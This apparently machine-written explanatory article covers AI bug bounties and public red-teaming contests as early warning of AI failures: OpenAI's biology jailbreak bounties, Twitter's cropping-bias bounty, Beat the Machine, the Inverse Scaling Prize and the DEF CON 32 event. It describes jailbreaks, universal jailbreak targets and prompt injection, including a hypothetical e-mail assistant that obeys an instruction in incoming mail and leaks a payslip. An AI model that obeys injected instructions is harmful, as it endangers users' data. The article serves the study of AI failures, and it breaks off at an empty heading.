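# Public bounties and challenges as early warning of AI failures

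## How public bounties and challenges work, and what early warning means

A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product. A challenge is a public contest with a set target, published rules and prizes for making a system fail in a specified way. Bounties have been common in the software industry for decades. Since the late 2010s, researchers and AI developers have adapted them to AI, chiefly to chatbots and lately to agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing or sending messages on a user's behalf. They hope that a large and varied crowd will find failures that a developer's own staff missed. They also hope it will find the worst failures before anyone is harmed, though a programme can find many failures and still find them too late to prevent harm.

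### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Organisations that collect reports of AI failures use overlapping terms for them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, offers usable definitions. Its broadest term is "flaw", which means a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or use, whether or not harm has followed.

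Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads a customer's e-mail and can send replies. The company promises that the assistant acts only on the customer's requests, but it sometimes treats a sentence in an incoming message as a request. That behaviour is a flaw from the day the product goes on sale, even if nobody has noticed it. A safety engineer would call it a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. For example, a club newsletter might ask readers to pass it on to everyone they know, and the assistant might do so although nobody meant any harm. A security specialist would call the same behaviour a vulnerability, thinking of a thief who writes such a sentence on purpose. Longpre and colleagues define the two terms in the same words and distinguish them by the profession that uses them.

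An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. In the example, the incident occurs when the assistant sends the customer's payslip to a stranger. A tester who gets the assistant to misbehave on her own dummy account, with invented data, shows the flaw without causing the harm, and bounties exist to pay for such demonstrations.

### Bounties, challenges, disclosure programmes and hired experts

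A disclosure programme is a channel through which outsiders may report flaws, with or without payment. Unpaid programmes usually offer recognition and some protection from legal action. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, classified the published policies of 264 AI vendors. They counted a policy as a bounty if it promised money, as a disclosure programme if it set out scope and rules for reports, and as a security contact if it gave only an e-mail address and a few lines of text. They found no channel of any kind for 96 of the vendors, or 36 per cent.

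Unlike bounties, challenges have a fixed task and usually an end date. The organiser need not be the company whose system is under attack. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported on a third-party contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak models from leading AI companies. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model's safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training or filters, that should stop the model from giving harmful help.

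In private testing, a developer picks specialists, often known as a red team, and contracts to pay them a salary or fee whatever they find. *AI Safety Bounties*, a study Patrick Levermore wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, sets out the case for adding a crowd. Salaried testers have a reason to go easy on their employer's work, and a small team looks in fewer places than a large and mixed one. But a crowd engages unevenly and knows the system less well. Companies often use both. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brought in the firm Cathedral Systems to help test its infrastructure and announced higher bounties at the same time, according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. There are also hybrids, such as bounties open only to invited testers.

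### From target to warning

Most programmes aim for the same sequence of events. A company or a third party announces which systems outsiders may test, which failures count, and what the reward is. An outsider who finds a failure sends a report with the steps needed to reproduce it. Staff check whether the report is valid and new, and rate its severity. Engineers then fix the flaw, and somebody warns others who need to know, such as users, rival companies with similar products, or the public.

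For the e-mail assistant, the chain would start with the tester and her dummy account. The company would reproduce what she saw, rate it as serious because strangers could obtain private documents, pay her, change the product, and tell two competitors whose assistants work the same way. Any of these steps can fail. She may not know where to send the report; Longpre and colleagues spoke to AI researchers who were unaware of the reporting channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The employee who opens the report may dismiss it as a curiosity.

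The last two steps, fixing the flaw and warning others, are harder for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can often patch a software bug, and the finder soon sees the result. Rethink Priorities expected many AI flaws to be too complicated for a quick patch and to need work in a future version of the model. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

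### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the report of a flaw and the first harm that the flaw causes or would have caused. If the tester reports on 1 March and a thief first exploits the assistant on 10 April, the lead time is 40 days. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the company can respond. If it needs 5 days to check the report and 20 to fix the flaw, it has 15 days to spare. If the fix has to wait three months for the next version of the model, the company can prevent the first harm only by restricting the assistant in the meantime.

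Write *L* for the lead time, *C* for the time spent on checking and *F* for the time spent on fixing. The company's own customers are safe if

*L* > *C* + *F*.

Customers of a competitor with the same flaw are protected only after *C* + *W* + *F*′, where *W* is the added delay before the competitor hears of the flaw and *F*′ is the time it needs to fix it. If nobody passes the report on, *W* has no limit, and a prompt fix at the first company does not protect the competitor's customers.

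Early warning therefore has three conditions. Someone must find and report the flaw before it does harm, so that *L* is greater than zero. The people who receive the report must recognise that the flaw is serious, since otherwise the report sits in a queue and *C* grows. And they must act on it before the lead time runs out. Counts of reports and payments mostly show whether people find flaws, and are little evidence of whether recipients recognise the serious ones and act in time.

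Lead time is also hard to measure. When a warning prevents a harm, nobody can observe when that harm would have happened, so lead time can be measured directly only for warnings that failed. A company that fixes forty reported flaws in a year may have prevented forty harms or none. Estimating how many it prevented requires other evidence, such as signs that criminals were already looking for the same flaws.

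### How the idea reached AI

Netscape offered rewards for bugs in a test version of its web browser in 1995. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd later ran bounty programmes for many companies, and the US government opened its first, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might abuse AI and how to prevent it, asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer bounties for exploits specific to AI, and whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay where a vendor could not or would not, as with free tools that academics had written. It also asked whom the finder of a flaw should notify, how much notice to give before publication, and what the equivalent of patching is for an AI system.

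In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) drew on a 59-author report from the previous year to call for "bias and safety bounties", which would reward outsiders who found unfair or unsafe behaviour in released systems. They wrote that much of what people then knew about harms from AI came from academics and journalists who had limited access to the systems and often hostile relations with the developers. Software security had begun with similar hostility, and bounties had eased it by paying finders and giving companies time to repair a flaw before it became public. In July 2021, Twitter had offered bounties for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Avin and colleagues presented bounties alongside red teams, outside audits and incident sharing, and warned that developers still had to look for flaws themselves before release.

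The next trial was only weak evidence against the idea. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's staff learned nothing valuable from the entries beyond further examples of known problems, and blamed this mainly on mistakes in how OpenAI set up the contest. OpenAI also spent only between a hundredth and a tenth as much time on the contest as on outside red-teaming and audits of GPT-4.

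Meanwhile, users were finding failures without any programme. When people were provoking Microsoft's Bing chatbot into strange replies, Matthew Gray's forum post *Recommendation* described users competing on Twitter to make new models misbehave. They gained notoriety, and developers learned of the failures at the same time as the public. Gray urged companies to offer a monitored contact for reports, a stated waiting period before publication, and cash.

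OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty that April. On the first day it paid for 14 vulnerabilities, at an average of $1,287.50, and about three-quarters of submissions were accepted or rejected within three hours, SC Magazine reported. These were conventional security bugs, as the rules excluded jailbreaks and anything else about the content of prompts and responses. TechTarget quoted OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed"; people who found them were to use a separate form. OpenAI had a point about repairs, which the 2018 report had also raised about patching, but the difficulty of fixing a flaw is a weaker reason not to pay for warnings. A company can respond to a flaw it cannot yet fix, and Rethink Priorities noted that a grave enough finding could justify closing access to a model until a fix exists.

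### The Rethink Priorities models

Levermore's study is the fullest early attempt to design a bounty for AI safety. He defined it as a scheme that pays members of the public, or people who have proved themselves in earlier contests, per issue and without a salary, to attack the model's behaviour rather than the company's computers. He proposed three designs, in a recommended order, based on interviews with staff at AI companies, safety researchers and bounty organisers.

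| | Capability bounty | Company-run contest | Invited testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Independent testing body or government | The AI company | Third party, with the company's consent |
| What wins | A dangerous capability that expert auditors had not yet shown | A finding that a panel of judges considers worth the effort to solve | Broad criteria, applied by judges |
| Who may enter | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 vetted people |
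| Access | Public version | Public version | Private systems and extra tools |
| Timing | After release | After release | Possibly before release |
| Single prize | $1,000 to $1 million | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Expected cash cost | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Staff time | 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |

The staff figures are sums of the study's itemised estimates, but the totals stated in the study are 1.5 months for the contest and four months for the invited testers. Levermore put the capability bounty first because precise criteria can support large prizes, which attract skilled people who distrust a judging panel's subjective judgement. In a variant of the contest, a tester would propose a line of attack and agree a price before starting.

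Timing complicates that ranking. The two designs open to everyone start after release, when people with bad intentions have the same access as the testers. Alex Rice of HackerOne accepted this in his interview, but argued that well-resourced attackers will find a dangerous use if one exists, so having more well-meaning people looking improves the odds of finding it first. Only the design with invited testers might start earlier, so only it has a real chance of a positive lead time on a flaw that would do harm within days of release. Levermore ranked it third, but he had aims besides repair, including finding talented testers and producing public examples that would persuade policymakers to take AI risks seriously.

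Software bounties attracted roughly one registered participant for every $50 in prizes, but he expected AI safety bounties to do less well because AI flaws are harder to fix. He also thought that, as models grew more capable, a crowd searching for dangerous behaviour might at some point cause the accident or spread the knowledge that the programme was meant to prevent. He recommended running trials and reviewing each year whether they were still safe.

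### Programmes from 2024 to 2026

Safety bounties have since become more common, as Levermore acknowledged in a later note to his study. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it was expanding its model safety bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, and OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular harms such as biological risk.

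Most of the industry has moved more slowly. Piao and colleagues traced the first mention of AI flaws in a vendor's policy to 2018, but only 48 of the 264 vendors in their 2025 study addressed them. Policies covered prompt injection, the type of flaw in the e-mail assistant, in 71 per cent of cases and jailbreaking in 27 per cent. After comparing the policies with academic papers and 320 recorded incidents, they concluded that vendors tended to clarify their rules on AI flaws after researchers had described the problems and incidents had occurred.

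OpenAI still offers its largest rewards for conventional security vulnerabilities. In November 2026 it added bonuses that raise the top payout in its security programme to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The highest base award, for exceptional critical vulnerabilities, stayed at $100,000.

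## Turning an expected failure into a public challenge

Before opening a contest, the organiser has to decide what entrants submit, what counts as success and what the company receives. The worry that an e-mail assistant might hand private documents to strangers is too vague for a contest, because testers would not know what to try and judges might disagree about whether an attempt had succeeded. Organisers have used at least four kinds of target: a fixed set of questions that a model should refuse to answer, a broad class of harm with a panel to judge it, errors that a model makes with high confidence, and tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

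### A fixed set of prohibited questions

OpenAI's biology bounties address the fear that a chatbot will give someone dangerous help with biology. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. Nobody can try every such request, so OpenAI uses a short list of questions as a sample. Anthropic set a similar challenge in February 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed that September with ten questions on biology and chemistry.

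OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications on 23 April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions using a single prompt. The prompt had to work in a chat with no earlier messages and without triggering OpenAI's moderation, which checks for prohibited content. A prompt that got only four answers, or got all five but triggered moderation, did not win, though OpenAI could pay a smaller award at its discretion. The program covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding application, so a prompt that worked only in ChatGPT did not qualify.

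The more questions a prompt must clear to win, the closer to universal it has to be. Suppose a prompt gets past the safeguards on 80 per cent of prohibited biology questions, and its success on each question is independent of the others. It would have about a 33 per cent chance of clearing five questions (0.8⁵) and about an 11 per cent chance of clearing ten (0.8¹⁰). Success on related questions is probably correlated, which would raise both figures. Even so, a prompt that would help a malicious user four times out of five exposes a serious flaw, but it could easily miss the main prize.

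A malicious user does not need a universal prompt, since several prompts that each unlock a few answers could work together. The GPT-5 contest allowed for this with a separate $10,000 prize for the first team to clear all ten questions with more than one prompt. The GPT-5.5 rules had no such prize and left awards for partial successes to OpenAI's discretion.

OpenAI made the rules public but chose who took part, inviting testers from a vetted list and considering applications from others. Applicants for the GPT-5 contest needed experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk, and sent a 150-word plan. By July 2026 the form asked for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. Successful applicants must have an existing ChatGPT account and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testing of GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

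On 9 July, before that period ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private programme. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 would remain in scope, and OpenAI would tell testers of later changes. NDTV reported that the company's goal was to keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. A standing programme suits that goal better than a contest with an end date, because testers can start on a new model as soon as OpenAI adds it. Testing in the GPT-5 contest began on 16 September 2025, after OpenAI had deployed the model.

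A successful entry gives OpenAI a prompt it can rerun and a result that is hard to dispute. The weakness is that someone at OpenAI had to think of the danger first. The main prize doesn't cover harmful advice on subjects outside the five questions, or harmful advice that the model gives only after a long conversation.

### A broad harm and a panel of judges

Twitter took the opposite approach in 2021, when it wanted to hear about harms its staff had not thought of. The company had been cropping photographs with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first. Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that in September 2020 a user showed that the algorithm kept cutting Barack Obama out of an image that also contained a white politician. Twitter's tests confirmed that the model treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company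 began to show ordinary photographs uncropped on its mobile timeline.

Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) then gave outsiders the model and the cropping code and asked them to find further harms. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Entrants submitted a written account of their results and a link to a demonstration of the harm, according to the press article *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms*. The rules listed denigration, stereotyping, misrecognition, under-representation, and reputational, psychological and economic harm. The news report *Twitter image cropping algorithm bias competition bounty def con* also describes a distinction between unintentional harms, which a well-meaning user could cause with an ordinary picture, and intentional harms, which someone could cause with a specially designed image.

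Four judges scored the entries against a rubric. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* calls writing that rubric the hardest part of the project. It had to be concrete enough for judges to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms and methods that nobody at Twitter had foreseen. The rubric gave different points for different kinds of harm and focused on representational harms, which concern how a system portrays or leaves out groups of people, because researchers had paid less attention to them. The judges marked each entrant's code and her argument for why the approach and perspective were relevant.

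The five prizes, which HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* lists, came to $7,000.

| Award | Prize | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First place | $3,500 | The model favours faces that are slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned |
| Second place | $1,000 | It rarely picks out people with white hair in group pictures; the entry also studied photographs that include people with disabilities |
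| Third place | $500 | It favours English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It prefers emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | A plain border around an image prevents the crop |

A contest limited to race and gender would have missed several of these problems. Entrants also reported some that affected veterans and religious groups, and *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (Vanian, 2021) mentions a finding that the algorithm tended to remove people in turbans, hijabs and other head coverings.

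The judges had no common unit for comparing a preference for certain emojis with a tendency to overlook old people. The second-placed entry supported part of the winning one, since both had found an age bias by different methods. Other results are hard to score at all. In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő tested the same algorithm on pictures of cheap and expensive things and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. She thought this could lead to stereotyping and under-representation, but a judge could accept all her measurements and still doubt that anyone would be harmed.

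A company also needs people who can respond to such varied findings. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which studies and campaigns against harm from algorithms, argued that organisations need "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on reports. Vanian thought it unclear what Twitter would do with the results. Twitter later said it would use the rubric in its own risk assessments. The warning came late for users of its cropping tool, who had complained almost a year earlier. Other companies could still benefit, because saliency models are common and Twitter's had been trained on publicly available eye-tracking data.

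### Errors made with confidence

Some AI systems classify things and attach a probability to each decision. When the probability is near 50 per cent, staff know that the decision needs checking. The dangerous mistakes are the ones the system is nearly certain about, because staff have no reason to check them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a contest that pays people to find these "unknown unknowns".

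Their main example is a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the firm's classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of page. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them. To find that page, staff would have to read all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Checking the classifier's least certain decisions first takes less work, but it makes staff less likely to find the mistakes it made with high confidence.

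The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them for the addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. They needed several attempts to make this work. In the first version, players waited minutes or hours while other people checked their pages, and could not tell whether they were doing well. The second version showed the classifier's decision at once. Players then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than the hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

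The researchers therefore split the contest into two tasks, one for missed hate speech and one for false alarms, so the system could quickly reject pages of the wrong kind. They also replaced the flat bonus with one that grew with the size of the error, up to 50 cents. Trusted people outside the contest still had to confirm what each page contained before a bonus became final.

The simplest formula that fits their description uses *p* for the probability of hate speech that the classifier assigns to a page, and *y* for the verdict of the human judges, which is 1 for hate speech and 0 otherwise:

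bonus in cents = 50 × |*y* − *p*|.

When the judges agree that a page is hate speech, the player earns more if the classifier gave that label a lower probability. She earns 49 cents if the probability was 2 per cent, which is a confident error, and 37.5 cents if it was 25 per cent. At 60 per cent, the classifier was right but with low confidence, and she earns 20 cents. The rule thus encourages players to look for confident errors, and the researchers did not have to know in advance what those errors would be about.

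Attenberg and colleagues compared the contest with a standard check, in which staff inspect a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's levels of confidence. The hate-speech classifier had mislabelled 27 per cent of the pages players submitted, against 9 per cent of the sample. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were more than 25 per cent and 16 per cent. A quarter of the errors from the contest were severe, meaning that the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100 per cent confidence. Most errors in the random samples were on pages that scored close to the classifier's decision threshold.

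These percentages somewhat overstate the contest's efficiency, because players could see the classifier's decision before they submitted a page, and the pages they discarded were not counted. A comparison per hour of work would have been fairer. There is stronger evidence that the contest found a different sort of error. The researchers trained new models on the mistakes from each method. Models trained on the contest's mistakes performed well on other mistakes from the contest, so players had probably found whole areas that the classifier missed rather than scattered oddities. But models trained on mistakes from either the contest or the random sample did poorly on mistakes from the other. A firm that ran only one of the two checks would have missed much of what the other found.

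Google used a similar target for images in 2021. Participants in its challenge searched a public collection of photographs, under 24 set labels, for real pictures that image-recognition models would confidently misread, according to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021). *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives crowd workers more help. It first derives simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident decisions, then gives workers a rule to challenge.

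All of these contests need an agreed correct answer. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute whether a page was hate speech, but people often do. Their payment also depends on the classifier's confidence and not on harm, so an obscure insult and a call to violence earn the same bonus if the classifier misses both with equal certainty. A chatbot that writes free text gives no single probability for a judge to compare with the truth.

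### Failures that grow with scale

Language models usually improve as developers increase their scale, meaning the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training), the amount of training text and the computation spent on training. Inverse scaling is the opposite pattern, in which models get worse at a task as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The contest used tests of existing models to learn about larger ones.

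One winning entry took ordinary multiple-choice questions and added the word "not". For example, a model had to choose "dog" or "pigeon" as the thing a beagle is not a type of. The smallest models guessed at random and were right about half the time. Many larger models were good enough to connect beagles with dogs but overlooked the "not", so they did worse than chance. If someone tells such a system to avoid a side effect, the instruction might make the side effect more likely.

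An entry had to contain at least 300 examples with their correct answers, and the organisers recommended about 1,000. Entrants also supplied a graph of how GPT-3 models of several sizes performed, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the task on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not test, to guard against examples that suited the quirks of one family of models. Paid workers also checked the answers, because an answer key full of mistakes would produce inverse scaling by itself, as better models would disagree with it more often. On the winning tasks, the workers agreed with the key at least 98 per cent of the time.

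Reviewers scored entries on how strong the trend was, whether it appeared in different models, how important and novel the task was, how fully the examples covered the behaviour, and whether the result held when someone rebuilt the task from its description. The contest had two rounds so that entrants could improve their first entries using the reviewers' comments. It drew 50 entries in the first round and 49 in the second.

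The organisers had offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes, so entrants received $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Many tasks showed the trend the organisers were looking for, but none gave strong enough evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

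McKenzie and colleagues traced the failures on the winning tasks to four likely causes. On some tasks, models repeated text they had memorised when the instructions called for something else. On others, they copied common human mistakes, such as errors in logic. Sometimes, as with the beagle, they solved an easier problem that resembled the real one. The prompts for the remaining tasks contained correct but misleading examples. In Hindsight Neglect, for instance, a model had to say whether a bet was wise given the odds, after seeing examples in which every wise bet had happened to pay off.

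A clear trend can still come from a poor test. In one logic task, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so most models scored close to either 100 per cent or zero. A score near zero could mean that a model reasons badly or that it has come to prefer "No". The trend was real, but the organisers' explanation, that larger models had learned a human fallacy, is only one possibility.

### When the trends reversed

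In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, forming a U-shaped curve, and on one it improved throughout. They suggest that medium-sized models can do the easier, distracting task, while large ones can ignore it and do the intended task, but they did not test this explanation.

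Even where performance began to rise with scale, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on several tasks. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 per cent with GPT-4. But GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on a task that asked for a familiar quotation with a different ending.

The trend on the prompt-injection task reversed in the more worrying direction, from improvement to decline. The task tested whether a model would repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Obeying the command is the same flaw as in the e-mail assistant. Models improved until training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, because the smallest could not do the exercise at all. Beyond that point they got worse, as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored. Researchers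 who had tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the problem was going away.

A trend is therefore weak evidence of what the next model will do. In the PaLM tests, the original trend continued in the same direction for four of 11 tasks. A developer who treated each falling curve as a forecast would have raised several false alarms. It could have been a worse mistake to rely on an improving curve and stop testing for prompt injection shortly before it became serious.

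The tasks are more useful than the forecasts. Once somebody has written 300 questions with agreed answers, a developer can easily test a new model on them before release and see whether the failure has appeared. The warning then arrives before any customer has the model, whether the trend with scale continues or reverses. But the test has to use the model as customers will use it. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, all four remaining inverse scaling trends became flat or U-shaped, but most users do not supply worked examples.

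Scale can also mean how much computation a model uses to reason before it answers, which newer models can vary. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. The same model can therefore pass a test at one reasoning setting and fail it at another.

### Clear verdicts and unexpected findings

| Target | What entrants submit | Success test | What the organiser receives | Main weakness |
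|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (OpenAI) | One prompt | The model answers all five questions without triggering moderation | A prompt that staff can rerun | Covers only dangers that the organiser already had in mind |
| Broad harm (Twitter) | A written analysis and a demonstration | Judges' scores against a rubric | Varied accounts of possible harm | No common unit for comparing harms |
| Confident errors (Beat the Machine) | A web page | Human judges contradict the classifier; the bonus grows with the error | Errors that reveal blind spots | Needs an agreed truth, and ignores how much an error matters |
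| Inverse scaling | At least 300 questions with answers | Larger models do worse, including models the entrant has not seen | A test for future models | The trend may reverse |

A challenge with a narrow target is easy to judge because the organiser has mostly decided beforehand what counts as a failure. A tester wins if GPT-5.5 answers the five questions, so she can usually tell whether she has won before she submits anything. However, such a contest finds only the failures the organiser already feared. Entrants in Twitter's more open contest found biases that the company had not looked for, but a panel had to judge the value of each finding.

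Beat the Machine and the Inverse Scaling Prize partly escape this trade-off. Entrants to Beat the Machine had to find confident decisions that people rejected, and entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to find tasks on which scores fell as models grew. Both contests allowed any topic, and the organisers could still check most of each claim by computer. However, they could not measure importance. It did not count towards the bonus in Beat the Machine, and a lack of it was the main reason why nobody won the higher awards in the Inverse Scaling Prize. This is a serious gap for a company that wants early warning, because staff who receive hundreds of valid failures still have to work out which of them could hurt someone.

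An organiser can also use an open contest to produce a narrow test. The Inverse Scaling Prize published its winning tasks, so Google's researchers could run them on a larger model than the contest had used. Turning Twitter's winning entries into a similar test would have taken more work, because someone would first have had to decide which pictures to test and how much unequal treatment to tolerate.

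## What outside testers need to know and be allowed to do

A tester who reports that an AI system has failed must be able to say what it should have done instead. This is easy for the e-mail assistant, because the company promised that the assistant would act only on the customer's requests, but many AI products come with no such promise. Testers also need to know which version to try, which failures the company will accept and how it will judge them. And they need some assurance that the company will not sue them or close their accounts. A public bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024 ran into problems because testers lacked some of this information.

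### The DEF CON 32 event

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, Generative Red Team 2, from the judges' side. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a new model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. They deliberately included claims that no model could live up to, namely that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would stop the harmful ones. Participants had to show that the system did not behave as the card described.

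Each report contained prompts, the model's outputs and an argument that the outputs contradicted the model card. The judges asked whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it conflicted with the documentation. Software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model behaved well. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

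McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports were accepted. They mention awards of $50 and $500, and a bonus of $1,000 for the best body of work. If there were no other awards, the organisers paid for between 20 and 110 reports. The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, usually because the submission contained only one example of a known kind of failure. Every language model sometimes gives a bad answer, so one example does not show that a model is worse than its documentation says.

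This surprised participants who were used to computer security, where one working exploit is enough. One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that made the model produce harmful text, and the judges kept rejecting them. During the first day the judges changed the rules to offer $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the day the judges stopped paying the $50 award for jailbreaks. The early rejections and this change both frustrated the engineer, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend that programmes recognise single examples but limit how many they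 pay for.

A participant with a background in policy research found that the card's broad claim implied OLMo was suitable for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, sometimes with invented content. The Allen Institute had already ruled out this use in another document, which the participants had not seen. The organisers then added the exclusion to the card. They argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents, in which lawyers gave courts case law that other chatbots had made up. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who never opened the card could still get the same advice from OLMo.

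### Intended behaviour

The event tried out parts of a proposal from earlier that year, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). In software security, coordinated disclosure means telling the affected company first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Cattell and colleagues want to extend this to failures that are not security holes, such as bias. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design, so a company has to publish the intent and scope before anyone can report a flaw. The intent is what the system is for, with measures of how well it should work. The scope sets out the system's limits, including known problems the company does not expect to fix within a year.

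In one sample statement, a company promises that its malware detector will have a false positive rate of 0.001 on each customer's data. A customer with 200,000 harmless files should therefore expect about 200 false alarms, so a tester who finds 200 has not found a flaw, but one who finds 2,000 has. Without a published rate, the tester and the company could argue indefinitely about whether 200 errors are too many.

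Under the proposal, a tester submits sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the card. The company checks that the samples support her claim and that the behaviour is outside the intent and not on the list of known problems. It can also reject the report if it finds the samples unrepresentative. She can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential company data to settle the dispute. If the company accepts the report, it keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, since a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. At DEF CON, volunteers helped participants argue their case, and staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, so the event did not test the independent panel.

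A weakness of this approach is that it favours companies that promise little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with a sparse one from Mistral, whose model is meant as a base for other people's products. They propose a "common use" clause, which would require a company to accept reports about any use that a certain share of users had adopted, even if the company never intended it. They don't specify the share, and outsiders would depend on the company to measure it. McGregor and colleagues consider listing the permitted uses instead and treating all others as unsupported. This would be clearer for testers, but it goes against how developers usually present general-purpose models.

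In 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed statement of intended behaviour for a model called Claude Fable 5. The company runs classifiers alongside the model to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, which it sorted into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request |
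| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

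Anthropic also listed topics that these filters do not cover, such as cheating in games. It does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model, because it publishes those instructions itself.

A tester can tell from this list that getting Fable 5 to help with ransomware is a failure worth reporting, and that getting it to help with scanning a public system is not. The list is less clear about other cases. Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, and for these neither an answer nor a refusal is clearly wrong. Whether the filters should block a search for vulnerabilities depends on what other models can find, so a tester would have to try those models too, and her conclusion may change when a competitor releases a better one.

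### Version, scope and rubric

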